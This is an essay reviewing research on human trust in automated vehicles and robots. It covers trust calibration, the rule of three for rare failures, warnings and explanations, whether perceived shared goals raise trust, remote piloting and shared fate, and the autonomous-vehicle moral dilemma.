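Driver A's trust matches every car. Driver B trusts the worst car 18 points too much and the best car 18 points too little. B's average trust is 70, the same as the cars' average capability, so B would appear perfectly calibrated in a study that compared only averages. B's trust has poor resolution in Lee and See's sense, because it varies by only 4 points across cars whose capability varies by 40. Driver C has excellent resolution but undertrusts every car by 20 points, so C needs reassurance. B needs a way to tell the cars apart, because reassurance would make B's overtrust in the worst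 car more dangerous.

The participants in the melanoma study may have resembled B. Their average trust in the predictions, about 70 out of 100, did not differ significantly from the accuracy they had experienced. But the software's accuracy varied across the five sets of cases they had seen, and the set explained only 6.4% of the variation in their trust. Ventura and colleagues suspect that the match on average may have been due to chance.

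The specificity of trust can be functional or temporal. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity might rely on a car to keep its lane but not to brake for a stationary lorry. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust would drop when heavy rain began to interfere with the sensors and return when the rain stopped. Lee and See contrast this with trust that follows only long-term changes in capability. A driver with that kind of trust would notice over several months that the car had improved, but would trust it as much in the rainstorm as before it. A single questionnaire about the car as a whole, given at the end of the drive, would not show whether the driver's trust was specific in either way.

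### How much can one driver learn?

Drivers learn quickly about common failures. If a car brakes clumsily at every roundabout, its owner will know within a day. Rare failures take longer to discover, and simple mathematics can show how much longer.

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one mile. Assume that p is the same for every mile and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be after a clean run of n miles, set this chance equal to 5%:

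(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean run of n miles would have been less than 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean run cannot show that it is.

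A driver might cover 12,000 miles a year, while fatal crashes in the United States happen roughly once in every 100 million miles of driving.

| Distance without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12,000 miles (one year) | 1 in 4,000 miles |
| 720,000 miles (60 years) | 1 in 240,000 miles |
| 300 million miles (25,000 years) | 1 in 100 million miles |

After a year without a failure, the driver can rule out a failure rate above about three a year. After a lifetime without one, the upper limit on the failure rate is still more than 400 times the rate of fatal crashes among human drivers. If a car were a hundred times as deadly as a human driver, most of its owners would never have a reason to suspect it.

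Even 300 million miles may not be enough. A car exactly as safe as the human average would be expected to have three fatal crashes in that distance, so it would have a 95% chance of failing a test that allowed none. If it had one fatal crash, it would need about 474 million miles in total to support the same bound.

The calculation also treats every mile as alike, so it overstates the driver's experience. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should count the different situations a driver has seen a system handle, rather than distance or hours. Someone who has used lane-keeping for years on the same motorway is still inexperienced with it on a narrow road in snow. If a driver has been through 20 sets of roadworks without trouble, the exact form of the calculation gives an upper bound of about 14% on the chance of trouble at each set, regardless of how many motorway miles they drove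 in between.

Experience with a system can make people forget what they knew about its limitations. Walker and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, for the first time. The drivers read about the system in the owner's manual, then drove the same route 10 times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They gradually forgot limitations that they had read about but never encountered on the road, so the manual was a better guide than experience to rare and serious limitations.

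### Relying on other people's miles

A fleet can collect far more evidence than any one driver can. Waymo completed 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026. If those rides averaged five miles each, they covered more miles than one driver covers in 600 years. At that pace, the California rides alone would reach 300 million miles in a little over three years.

Pooling miles from different cars makes sense only if the cars are similar enough, and a software update can change how they behave. An average over all conditions may also hide a serious weakness in one condition, such as heavy rain. Researchers often study minor crashes because they are more common, but a car that rarely has minor crashes may not be as good at avoiding fatal ones.

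A passenger can't check any of this personally. Someone has to count the crashes, choose a fair comparison group of human drivers and make sure that the company has not left anything out. A passenger who relies on the resulting figure therefore relies on the company, and on any regulators and independent researchers who examined its data. Where even pooled records are too short, as with flood barriers that seldom close, engineers have to calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, and the public then relies on their calculation as well as on the barrier.

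A scandal at a regulator can therefore reasonably reduce a passenger's trust in a car that drives exactly as it did the day before. The scandal doesn't change the passenger's direct evidence about the car, but it weakens the indirect evidence, which was most of what the passenger had.

### Do warnings, explanations and training help?

The simplest remedy is to tell people about a machine's limits before they use it. Ventura and colleagues tested this by dividing participants into five groups. The first saw no example predictions in advance. The second saw examples in which the software was confident, the third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the software's prediction for the same skin mark.

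Ventura and colleagues measured how closely people's case-by-case trust matched the software's performance. Only the last group differed reliably from the group with no examples, and only on three of six performance measures. Whether people saw good or bad examples made no difference. A general questionnaire about trust in the system also showed no effect of the warning, after the researchers adjusted for prior differences between people, such as their general readiness to trust AI.

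On average, the instructions explained about 3% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched performance, while the set of cases explained about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that what people see a system do matters more than what they are told about it beforehand. But part of this difference may come from how the match was calculated, because the distance between trust and accuracy would have varied with the accuracy of each set even if every participant had given the same trust rating throughout.

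Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which may be because the participants never learned which predictions were correct. Drivers usually see whether a manoeuvre succeeds, so they have a better chance of learning from common mistakes. The result is more worrying for passengers, who often cannot tell whether an odd manoeuvre was an error or a sensible response to something they had not noticed.

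A system can warn people at the moment they need it by displaying its uncertainty. All the participants in the melanoma study saw a reliability score beside each prediction, so the study cannot show whether the score helped. Earlier experiments that Ventura and colleagues review suggest that people's trust often depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the accuracy or confidence a system reports. Displaying uncertainty also cannot warn people about errors the system makes with high confidence. Each set of cases in the melanoma study included such an error, and a car that calculates high confidence that the road is clear will not display uncertainty about a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

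Explanations carry a greater risk. The same review cites evidence that they can make a system seem more transparent and increase people's trust without reliably improving their decisions. When a car announces that it is slowing for a cyclist, the passenger has evidence that it has detected the cyclist. A fluent reason after every manoeuvre may be less useful, because the passenger might find it equally convincing when the manoeuvre was a mistake. To test an explanation, researchers need to include cases in which the machine is wrong and check whether trust falls in those cases, because a rise in average trust would not show that calibration had improved.

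Experiments in the same review found that it is more effective to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's advice, which reduces overreliance. This method suits a doctor assessing a photograph, but not a driver who has two seconds to act.

Drivers can practise beforehand, though, and Walker and colleagues regard malfunctions and recovery from them as a fundamental part of learning how far to trust a car. In an hour, a simulator can show a driver several failures that they might otherwise meet once in a lifetime, or never. The driver can learn what those failures look like and how to respond, but not how often to expect them, because the trainer chose how many to show.

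The evidence that practice improves calibration is weak. The Ulm drivers whose trust held up after they had practised an emergency stop may have learned when to expect one, or they may have become harder to discourage. To find out which, the experimenters would have had to check whether the drivers became more cautious near large white surfaces, where the car was likely to fail, and stayed relaxed elsewhere.

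Repairing trust after an error raises a similar difficulty. A robot that has let someone down three times is probably less trustworthy than it first seemed, and an apology does not change its software. So when apologies and promises do not fully restore trust, as in the study that Kalluri cites, the remaining distrust may be appropriate. Evidence that engineers have fixed the fault is a good reason for trust to recover, but an apology that restores trust without a fix makes calibration worse.

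### Is calibration the right aim?

Chiou and Lee (Jessica Lee of Arizona State University, not the John Lee of Lee and See), in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, doubt that better information will be enough to match trust to capability. In their account, research on calibration assumes that one person supervises a capable machine on a well-defined task and mainly needs to notice when it goes wrong. Designers then look for the right information to show at the right time. But in much real work, people have to make decisions while important facts are still missing, and extra information may tire them until they hand both the decision and the feeling of responsibility to the machine.

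Chiou and Lee would therefore study the relationship between person and machine as it develops, instead of asking only whether the person's trust has reached the correct level. The quality they want from the machine is responsivity, meaning that it can anticipate what would be useful in varied situations and provide it. Their working version has five criteria:

- **Ability:** the machine has the resources for its task and gives timely notice when it doesn't.
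- **Human-centred:** it anticipates the person's needs and notices when the person has missed a signal.
- **Collaboration:** it is clear who is doing what.
- **Contextualisation:** the machine keeps track of changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities.
- **Prioritisation:** it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with the goals of the person it is working with.

A partially automated car that met the first two criteria might detect that the driver had not seen a lane closure and ask for help early enough for the driver to look up and understand the problem. A car that gave every driver the same warning at a fixed distance might be equally accurate but much less useful. This supports Chiou and Lee's point, because a driver with perfectly calibrated trust can still crash if the car hands back control too late, and a trust questionnaire would not reveal that the late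 handover was the cause.

The proposal is still at an early stage. The researchers listed 15 problems that can affect trust at work, grouped them under the five criteria and searched for evidence. They found 2,981 articles and prioritized 315. They report substantial support for each criterion, but have not yet turned the criteria into a scoring system and tested it on people. They acknowledge the criticism that a relational view of trust is not yet specific enough for an experiment to disprove it.

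There are also good reasons to keep calibration as the aim, at least for machines that can kill. A car could be highly responsive, adapting to its passenger's preferences and reassuring them at the right moments, and still be bad at detecting pedestrians. The passenger would probably trust it more because of its responsiveness, and only a comparison with its crash record would show that this trust was too high. Many people also depend on these machines without interacting with them, such as a passenger asleep in an automated taxi or a family living behind a flood barrier. They can still trust the machine too much or too little.

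Calibration and responsivity conflict less than they first appear to. Under Chiou and Lee's ability criterion, the machine should signal when a situation exceeds its abilities, which people need to know to adjust their trust. Walker and colleagues, who defend calibration, want trust to follow the system's reliability continuously across situations, so they also see calibration as a process. Responsivity may be a good way to achieve calibration in machines that people supervise, but it cannot replace checking trust against the machine's performance.

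The prioritisation criterion raises a problem that neither approach solves. Chiou and Lee wrote for a military audience and used the commander's goals as their example of shared goals. In a driverless taxi, it is much less obvious who sets the goals or whether the passenger shares them.

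## Does trust depend on believing that the machine shares one's goals?

A driverless car has to balance its passenger's time against comfort, energy use and risk. Someone late for a train may want a different balance from someone with a sleeping child, and the company that programmed the car may prefer a third. Many researchers think people trust a machine more when they believe it balances these things as they would. The idea comes from studies of public trust in regulators and companies, and there is fairly little evidence that it also applies to machines.

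### Trust between people who hold the same values

Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a nuclear plant is safe, so they have to decide whom to believe. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) proposed that they believe those who seem to share their values on the matter at hand, an idea it calls salient value similarity. A value is salient if the situation brings it to mind, as concern for public health might be when a regulator rules on pesticides. In a survey of students at the University of Zürich, the model fitted answers about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Perceiving shared values was associated with trust, and trust was associated with seeing larger benefits and smaller risks.

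A survey like this cannot show whether trust or perceived similarity came first. Students who already like nuclear power may trust the industry for that reason, and then assume that its managers think as they do. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) concedes that most studies in the field are surveys that reveal little about causes.

*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003) separated trust, based on shared values, from confidence, based on past performance. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) describes an experiment that varied the two separately. In it, 152 students in London estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as mining, hang-gliding and riding a motorbike, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures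 were typically about 5% off the true risk, and the other's about 20%. The students first judged 16 activities with feedback, from which they could learn which adviser was more accurate, and then judged 16 more without feedback.

Each adviser also came with a photograph and a set of opinions, for example on whether money matters more than most things. The opinions either all matched the student's own or all contradicted them. Accuracy and shared values both raised trust, measured by the students' ratings and by how closely their estimates followed the advice. There was no sign that shared values raised trust in an accurate adviser more than in an inaccurate one.

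Perceived shared goals have a less certain effect on behaviour than on trust ratings. *Learning to Use and Assess Advice about Risk* (Twyman, Harries and Harvey, 2006) reports two earlier experiments in which people said they trusted advisers who seemed to share their values, but their stated trust did not correlate with how much they used the advice.

### Can a machine have goals to share?

People often treat computers as they treat one another, so they might also judge a machine by whether it seems to share their goals. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in behavioural trust between people dealing with artificial partners and those dealing with human ones. The evidence on self-reported trust was ambiguous. Even if people trusted both kinds of partner equally, they could do so for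 different reasons.

*A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) argues instead that shared values may guide trust in new situations, where past experience is little help. A client who values beauty can expect a beautiful building from an architect who values it too, even if the architect has never designed that kind of building. This argument does not depend on people mistaking machines for people. It has some force for cars, because their most dangerous failures are too rare for drivers to learn about from experience. An owner who knows what a car is designed to prioritize has some idea of what it will attempt in an emergency, but not of whether the attempt will work.

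The obvious objection is that a machine has no interests. A cruise control does not benefit from arriving early or suffer in a crash. People who say that it shares their goals may be judging the company that made it. The original theory was also about trust in people. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces a definition from Siegrist and colleagues' paper in which social trust is a willingness to rely on those responsible for managing a technology.

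Researchers find signs that people judge a system's makers. *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) measured trust in a driving assistant with a questionnaire that has a separate part on the developers' intentions. *Brand Perception and Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Brands in Japan* (Akahoshi, Shintani and colleagues, 2025) reported a survey on 25 brands, which found that Japanese companies were the most trusted and that recognising a brand greatly affected trust in it. But recognising a brand doesn't mean believing that its maker shares one's goals, and someone may trust a well-known carmaker only because it has been making good cars for decades.

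The reply to the objection is that a system can have goals without having interests. Software that chooses between actions needs some way to score them, and any scoring rule favours some outcomes over others. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, give a simple case. A person searches a series of buildings for threats, and a robot advises whether to send an armoured machine in first. The armour protects the person but takes time. The score for each building is:

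R = −w_h h − w_c c

Here h is the harm to the person, c is the time lost, and w_h and w_c are the weights given to each, which add up to 1. In the simulation, walking in on a threat unprotected costs 10 units of health, and using the armour costs 10 units of time. If the chance of a threat is d, then walking in has an expected cost of 10 w_h d, and the armour costs 10(1 − w_h). For a robot that considers only the current building, the armour is the better choice when:

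d > (1 − w_h) / w_h

A cautious person with a health weight of 0.8 therefore wants the armour whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%. A robot with a health weight of 0.6 recommends it only above 67%. At a chance of 40%, the robot advises going in without armour and the person thinks the advice reckless, even though both have calculated correctly.

A person can therefore disagree with the robot's scoring rule even if the robot does not want anything. The objection still has some force, though, because Bhat and colleagues call the rule "designer-set", which means that somebody chose the value 0.6. A person who distrusts that number may also distrust whoever chose it, and most experiments cannot distinguish the two. Perceived alignment covers both, since it is the belief that the goals of the system, or of its makers and operators, agree with one's own interests.

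### Cruise control with the driver's priorities

Verberne, Ham and Midden, of Eindhoven University of Technology, tested whether shared goals increase trust in adaptive cruise control. In their first experiment, people ranked four driving goals: energy efficiency, speed, comfort and safety. They then read about a system that had either the same ranking or the reverse, and they trusted the system more when its ranking matched their own.

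Including safety made this result hard to interpret. A participant who put safety first and was assigned the reversed system read about a cruise control that put safety last. Most people would distrust that system whatever they thought about shared goals.

The researchers therefore left safety out of their second experiment, described in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*. Sixty-one people ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed, then read descriptions of three cruise controls. One only told the driver when and how hard to brake or accelerate. Another braked and accelerated by itself and told the driver what it was doing, and the third braked and accelerated without telling the driver anything. All three systems had the participant's own ranking for half of the participants and the reverse ranking for the other half. Participants rated their trust in each system from 1 to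 7 on questions based on Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, though the paper calls these ratings "trustworthiness".

The average rating was 4.40 with shared goals and 3.95 without, but the evidence for a difference is weak (F(1,59) = 3.48). It is significant at the 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because the researchers had an earlier result to support their prediction. On the more usual two-tailed test, however, a difference this large would turn up about 7% of the time even if goals had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 0.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice what the experiment found.

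The kind of automation mattered more than goals did. The system that only gave information scored 4.78 and the silent one scored 3.65, a gap of 1.13 points, which is two and a half times the gap for goals. These gaps in points are a fairer comparison than the standard measure of effect size, partial eta squared, which was 0.30 for the kind of automation and 0.06 for goals. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the remaining variation that a factor accounts for. Differences between people added to that variation only for goals, because each participant rated all three kinds of automation but saw only one kind of ranking.

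Among the systems that took over the pedals, telling the driver what was happening raised the rating from 3.65 to 4.10. Sharing the driver's goals also raised it by 0.45 points.

Goals had a clearer effect on a separate measure of how acceptable the systems were, scored from −2 to +2. The average was 0.58 with shared goals and −0.10 without, a difference that is easily significant in a two-tailed test. The kind of automation mattered less than goals did on this measure. This seems reasonable, since a driver in a hurry might fully expect a fuel-saving cruise control to work and still not want it.

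All of this evidence comes from people reading descriptions at a computer rather than riding in a car. Each description also showed the participant's ranking and the system's together, which made a match or mismatch easy to notice, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected.

Even if the effect is real, it may not show that trust depends on believing the machine has good intentions. A cruise control that saves fuel when its driver wants speed serves that driver badly, and on Lee and See's definition, the driver ought to trust it less for that reason alone.

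### Similar faces, values and moral rules

Some similarities raise trust without giving people a reason for it. In another Eindhoven experiment, people played a game in which they could plan each of ten routes themselves or risk leaving it to a computer-generated character. They handed over more routes when the character copied their head movements a few seconds later. The students in Twyman and colleagues' study likewise put more trust in advisers of their own sex and age group. People can't tell from head movements how well a character plans a route, so part of what looks like trust in shared goals may be a general liking for whatever resembles them.

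*Trusting a virtual driver that looks, acts, and thinks like you* (2015) reports a later experiment by the same group, in which 111 people trusted a virtual driver more if it was similar to them, both before and after it drove them in a simulator. The similar driver resembled the participant in face, head movements and driving goals all at once, so the experiment can't show how much the shared goals contributed.

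Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tried to vary only an agent's values. Their 89 participants filled in a questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and tradition, and then received advice from five software agents on entering a building to rescue a hostage. The first agent's advice reflected the participant's two highest-ranked values, the second agent's reflected the next two, and so on down to the lowest. The manipulation failed, because participants saw the second agent as more similar to them than the first. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore analysed the participants' ratings instead, and found that perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. That figure probably overstates the effect of shared values, since someone who found an agent's advice sensible might well have rated the agent highly on both similarity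 and trust.

Experiments on shared moral values have produced conflicting results. In *Trust in Autonomous Cars*, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021) compared people's moral judgements with those of a car. A utilitarian judgement favours the greater good, such as saving the most lives, and a deontological one condemns deliberate harm even for that purpose. In two of their three experiments, they found no statistical evidence that sharing a deontological belief affected trust. In a later online experiment with 609 people, sharing either kind of judgement raised trust. These participants also thought that a car could not feel sympathy for potential victims, which lowered their trust, so agreeing with the car did not fully make up for its being a machine.

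In an experiment with 200 people, Chen, Zu and Song (2023), in *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust*, found that pairing utilitarian people with deontological cars increased trust more than pairing people with cars of their own moral type. This is the opposite of what value similarity predicts. One possible explanation is that people can approve of a rule in general but not want to ride in a car that might sacrifice them under it. The result would then reflect self-interest more than a difference in values.

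### A robot that learns its user's priorities

Telling people that a machine shares their goals is different from letting them find out through its behaviour. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, turned the building search into a computer game for 54 students. Each mission had 40 buildings. Sending in the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. After every building, the students used a slider to rate their trust in the program advising them.

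Each student played three missions with three different programs. The first used fixed weights for health and time and assumed that the student shared them. The second estimated the student's weights from the student's choices but still based its advice on its own. The third estimated the student's weights in the same way and adopted them. Both estimates were updated by Bayes' rule. If a student refused advice to walk in unprotected, weights that favour health became more probable, and another refusal shifted the estimate further. Comparing the last two programs separates the effect of estimating a person's priorities from the effect of acting on them.

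In the first experiment, the programs began with a good estimate, which the researchers had worked out from earlier players. In the second, they began with no information about what students wanted.

| | Fixed weights | Learned, not adopted | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (30 students): average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Experiment 2 (24 students): average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
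| Experiment 2: advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Experiment 2: team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the programs started with a good estimate of the students' priorities, adapting to each student made no difference to trust. Students were slightly less willing to rely on the adaptive program than on the fixed one, and Bhat and Shi suggest this may be because its changes made it less predictable. When the programs started without a good estimate, adapting raised trust by about 0.2, and students followed the advice more often. Estimating a student's priorities without adapting to them made almost no difference.

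This effect is larger than the one Verberne and colleagues found, and it appears in behaviour as well as ratings. But it is unclear whether the effect comes from goals or competence. The differences in team performance were not statistically significant, but students felt that they performed better with the adaptive program. Advice that ignores someone's priorities looks like bad advice, so a student who kept hearing it could stop trusting the program without thinking about its values.

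Bhat and colleagues' simulation assumes that trust depends on shared goals. Its imaginary person counts a recommendation as a success if it scored at least as well as the alternative by the person's own weights, and trust rises after a success and falls after a failure. Mismatched weights did little damage to trust when 30% of buildings contained threats, but a lot when 70% did. The simulation can show where a mismatch ought to matter, but not that real people react this way.

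In one of its stranger results, trust stayed low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, even though their goals matched. The robot acted on the chance of a threat, while the person judged the robot by the outcome, which was often an empty building and wasted time. A car that slows for a child who then stays on the pavement might lose its passenger's trust in the same way, even if the passenger would have wanted it to slow down.

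### Pilots who share the danger

Airline passengers can know nothing about a pilot's values and still have reason to think the pilot shares their most important goal, because a crash that kills them will probably kill the pilot too. This is called shared fate, meaning that whoever controls the vehicle faces the same danger as its occupants.

In *Remote control*, Joslin asks what happens when the pilot moves to the ground. Under one proposal, airliners would carry a single pilot, and a remote pilot would take over if that pilot collapsed. Remote pilots might also fly air taxis until the software was good enough to fly them alone. In accident transcripts from remotely piloted American military aircraft, crews sound oddly detached. One crew member remarks, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky." Joslin, who teaches aeronautics at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, suspects that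 remote pilots will accept more risk.

That detachment is easier to understand when nobody is on board, and it doesn't show that the same crew would be calm about losing four passengers. Joslin also cites experiments in which remote pilots flew less aggressively when their control station gave them sensations of movement. But a moving station gives a pilot more information about what the aircraft is doing, which might explain the gentler flying just as well as a sense of danger. The same doubt applies to Joslin's proposal for "virtual shared fate", which would add vibration, engine noise and even the smell of smoke. The pilot would feel more involved and might fly better, but would still be physically safe if the aircraft crashed.

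Being on board doesn't guarantee that a pilot shares the passengers' goals either. The Germanwings pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner did not share his passengers' wish to live, even though he would die with them. Joslin notes that remote control from the ground could conceivably have prevented that crash.

Software cannot die in a crash, so it cannot share the fate of the passengers it flies. If shared fate matters a great deal to trust, we should expect passengers to trust an aircraft less when no pilot is aboard, however capable its automation. This prediction does not cover autopilots used with a pilot at the controls.

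### Five ways to fly an air taxi

A NASA study happens to bear on this prediction, although it never mentions shared fate. Chancey and Politowicz, in *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, asked 200 Americans to read about an air taxi service and rate it on scales from 1 to 100. Each person read about only one of these arrangements:

- **Onboard pilot:** a pilot in the aircraft is entirely responsible for flying it.
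- **Remote control pilot:** a pilot on the ground is entirely responsible for one aircraft.
- **Dedicated remote operator:** a pilot on the ground is mostly responsible for one aircraft, with help from its automation.
- **Remote operator:** one person on the ground monitors many automated aircraft and can take control in an emergency.
- **System manager:** the automation is entirely responsible, and a person on the ground sends it updates on things like weather and traffic.

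Chancey and Politowicz used Lee and See's three bases of trust to measure trust in the automation and trust in the pilot or operator separately. They then tested whether changes in trust could explain changes in people's intention to use the service.

| Arrangement | Performance-based trust in automation | Purpose-based trust in automation | Process-based trust in pilot | Purpose-based trust in pilot | Intention to use |
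|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard pilot | 70.5 | 68.9 | 64.0 | 68.9 | 55.6 |
| Remote control pilot | 62.0 | 59.0 | 52.0 | 59.4 | 46.7 |
| Dedicated remote operator | 64.9 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 65.3 | 56.6 |
| Remote operator | 65.3 | 65.8 | 52.9 | 62.8 | 53.0 |
| System manager | 62.2 | 62.5 | 56.5 | 65.0 | 48.7 |

Purpose-based trust in the automation was 9.87 points lower with a remote control pilot than with an onboard one. Across all participants, each extra point of that trust went with a 0.55-point rise in intention to fly, holding the other two bases of trust constant. Multiplying the two figures gives a 5.43-point drop in intention that purpose-based trust can account for. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 11.88, so it only just excludes zero. This was the only significant indirect effect for trust in the automation.

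Performance-based trust may also matter. It fell almost as far, by 8.5 points, and each point of it was associated with a 0.43-point rise in intention. Multiplying the two gives a drop in intention of about 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant but isn't far from the 5.4-point drop for purpose-based trust. The study did not test whether the two drops differed from each other. The analysis also treats trust as a cause of intention, although the same people rated both on the same occasion.

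The results for trust in the human pilot were somewhat clearer. With a remote control pilot, lower trust in how the pilot worked (process) accounted for a 4.0-point drop in intention, and lower trust in the pilot's purpose accounted for a 6.9-point drop. With a remote operator in charge of many aircraft, only lower trust in process accounted for a significant drop, of 3.7 points. The paper's discussion attributes this drop to trust in purpose, but its results and tables clearly attribute it to trust in process.

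Shared fate explains these findings only partly. All four arrangements without a pilot on board lack it, but only the remote control pilot significantly lowered purpose-based trust, whether in the automation or in the human. The other three also scored lower than the onboard pilot. With about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a general drop of five or six points, so it doesn't rule out shared fate. But if shared fate were the main consideration, the system manager should have scored at least as low as the remote control pilot, and it scored slightly higher on both purpose ratings.

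The remote control pilot may simply have seemed to combine the drawbacks of both alternatives, with nobody on board and no automation described that could help if the pilot makes a mistake or the radio link fails. Participants may also have wondered why anyone would design such a service, which would lower their ratings of its purpose even if they never considered who dies in a crash. One of the four significant results could also be due to chance, since the study tested two dozen separate effects and stated no correction for multiple tests.

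### How much do goals count beside competence?

Twyman and colleagues' adviser experiment allows the most direct comparison because it varied both accuracy and shared values. Based on the statistics they report, the difference in accuracy moved students about half a standard deviation from equal trust in the two advisers, while shared values moved them about a quarter in either direction. Accuracy therefore had roughly twice the effect, even though one adviser agreed with the student on every question and the other on none.

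The evidence on cars suggests the same, though it comes from separate experiments. In Verberne and colleagues' experiment, shared goals raised trust in a cruise control by a little under half a standard deviation. In the 2025 validation study of the trust questionnaire, trust was 1.6 standard deviations higher for the self-driving car that performed well than for the one that performed badly. That difference is over three times as large, but a car that performs badly is much more serious than a cruise control with the wrong preference about fuel, and a more alarming difference in goals might have had a bigger effect. None of these experiments varied both the safety record and the goals of a moving machine.

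I think competence matters more to trust, and perceived alignment has a modest effect of its own, as long as the goals don't affect safety. When the goals do affect how the machine behaves, as in Bhat and Shi's second experiment, the effect can be about one standard deviation, but the person is then also getting advice that is worse by their own standards.

Even a modest effect can leave trust poorly calibrated. In the adviser experiment, shared values increased trust in the less accurate source as well as the more accurate one. A company that persuades customers that its car shares their priorities may gain trust in the same way without making the car any safer.

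## Whom should a machine protect when interests conflict?

A self-driving car that always obeyed its passenger could endanger everyone else. A late passenger benefits when the car overtakes a cyclist quickly and closely, but the cyclist bears most of the risk. The company that wrote the software wants to satisfy passengers and keep cyclists safe, but it also wants to sell rides, expand quickly and avoid bad publicity.

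### Cars people praise and cars they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) surveyed Americans online about cars that must kill either their passenger or pedestrians. They called a car utilitarian if it minimised deaths, even if that meant killing its passenger.

| People surveyed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% thought so |
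| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save just one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member rides with you? (1 to 100) | Median 50 for a protective car, 19 for a utilitarian one |
| 267 | How would you share 100 points among different algorithms? | The car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for other people and 33 as a car to buy |
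| 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? (0 to 100) | Average agreement below 50 in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such a law? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without it |

People wanted other people's cars to minimise deaths, but wanted their own cars to protect them. They were imagining a purchase they could not yet make, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that these attitudes might change.

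The preference makes sense for each buyer. Suppose everyone owns one car and walks equally often, and each car has a one-in-a-million chance over its lifetime of having to kill either its owner or ten pedestrians. The table gives one owner's risk of dying in such an event, in chances per million.

| | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is protective |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner's car is utilitarian** | 1 | 11 |
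| **Owner's car is protective** | 0 | 10 |

A utilitarian car adds 1 to its owner's risk. If all other cars are protective, each may kill ten pedestrians, which adds 10 to everyone's risk on foot. Whatever other people buy, the owner is safer by 1 in a protective car. But if everyone buys a protective car, everyone faces a risk of 10 instead of 1. This is a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

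A law could require every car to be utilitarian, but surveys suggest that fewer people would then buy one. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that if automated cars prevent many ordinary crashes, slower adoption could cause more deaths than the law prevents. That argument depends on people acting as they predicted in a survey. It also applies less to driverless taxis, because their passengers don't buy the car. The operator chooses one rule for its whole fleet, and passengers may never learn what it is.

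### Later experiments

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik objected in *Autonomous Vehicles* that earlier surveys had asked participants to imagine themselves only as passengers, although car owners are pedestrians too. In their first experiment, 300 people rated how moral each kind of car was and divided a budget of £50,000 between the kinds. Some read about a passenger, and others about someone who could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. The gap between what people approved of and what they would buy disappeared among those who considered both roles.

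This probably does not remove the dilemma. People who might be anywhere in the scene are in effect choosing a rule for every car, so they compare a risk of 1 with a risk of 10. A real buyer chooses only the car they will sit in, and a protective car still lowers their own risk by 1. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of which laws people would accept than of which cars they would buy.

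Pedestrians favour themselves too. In an experiment reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who took the pedestrian's viewpoint were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's viewpoint were the least willing. All groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose, but those who took the passenger's viewpoint remained the most reluctant.

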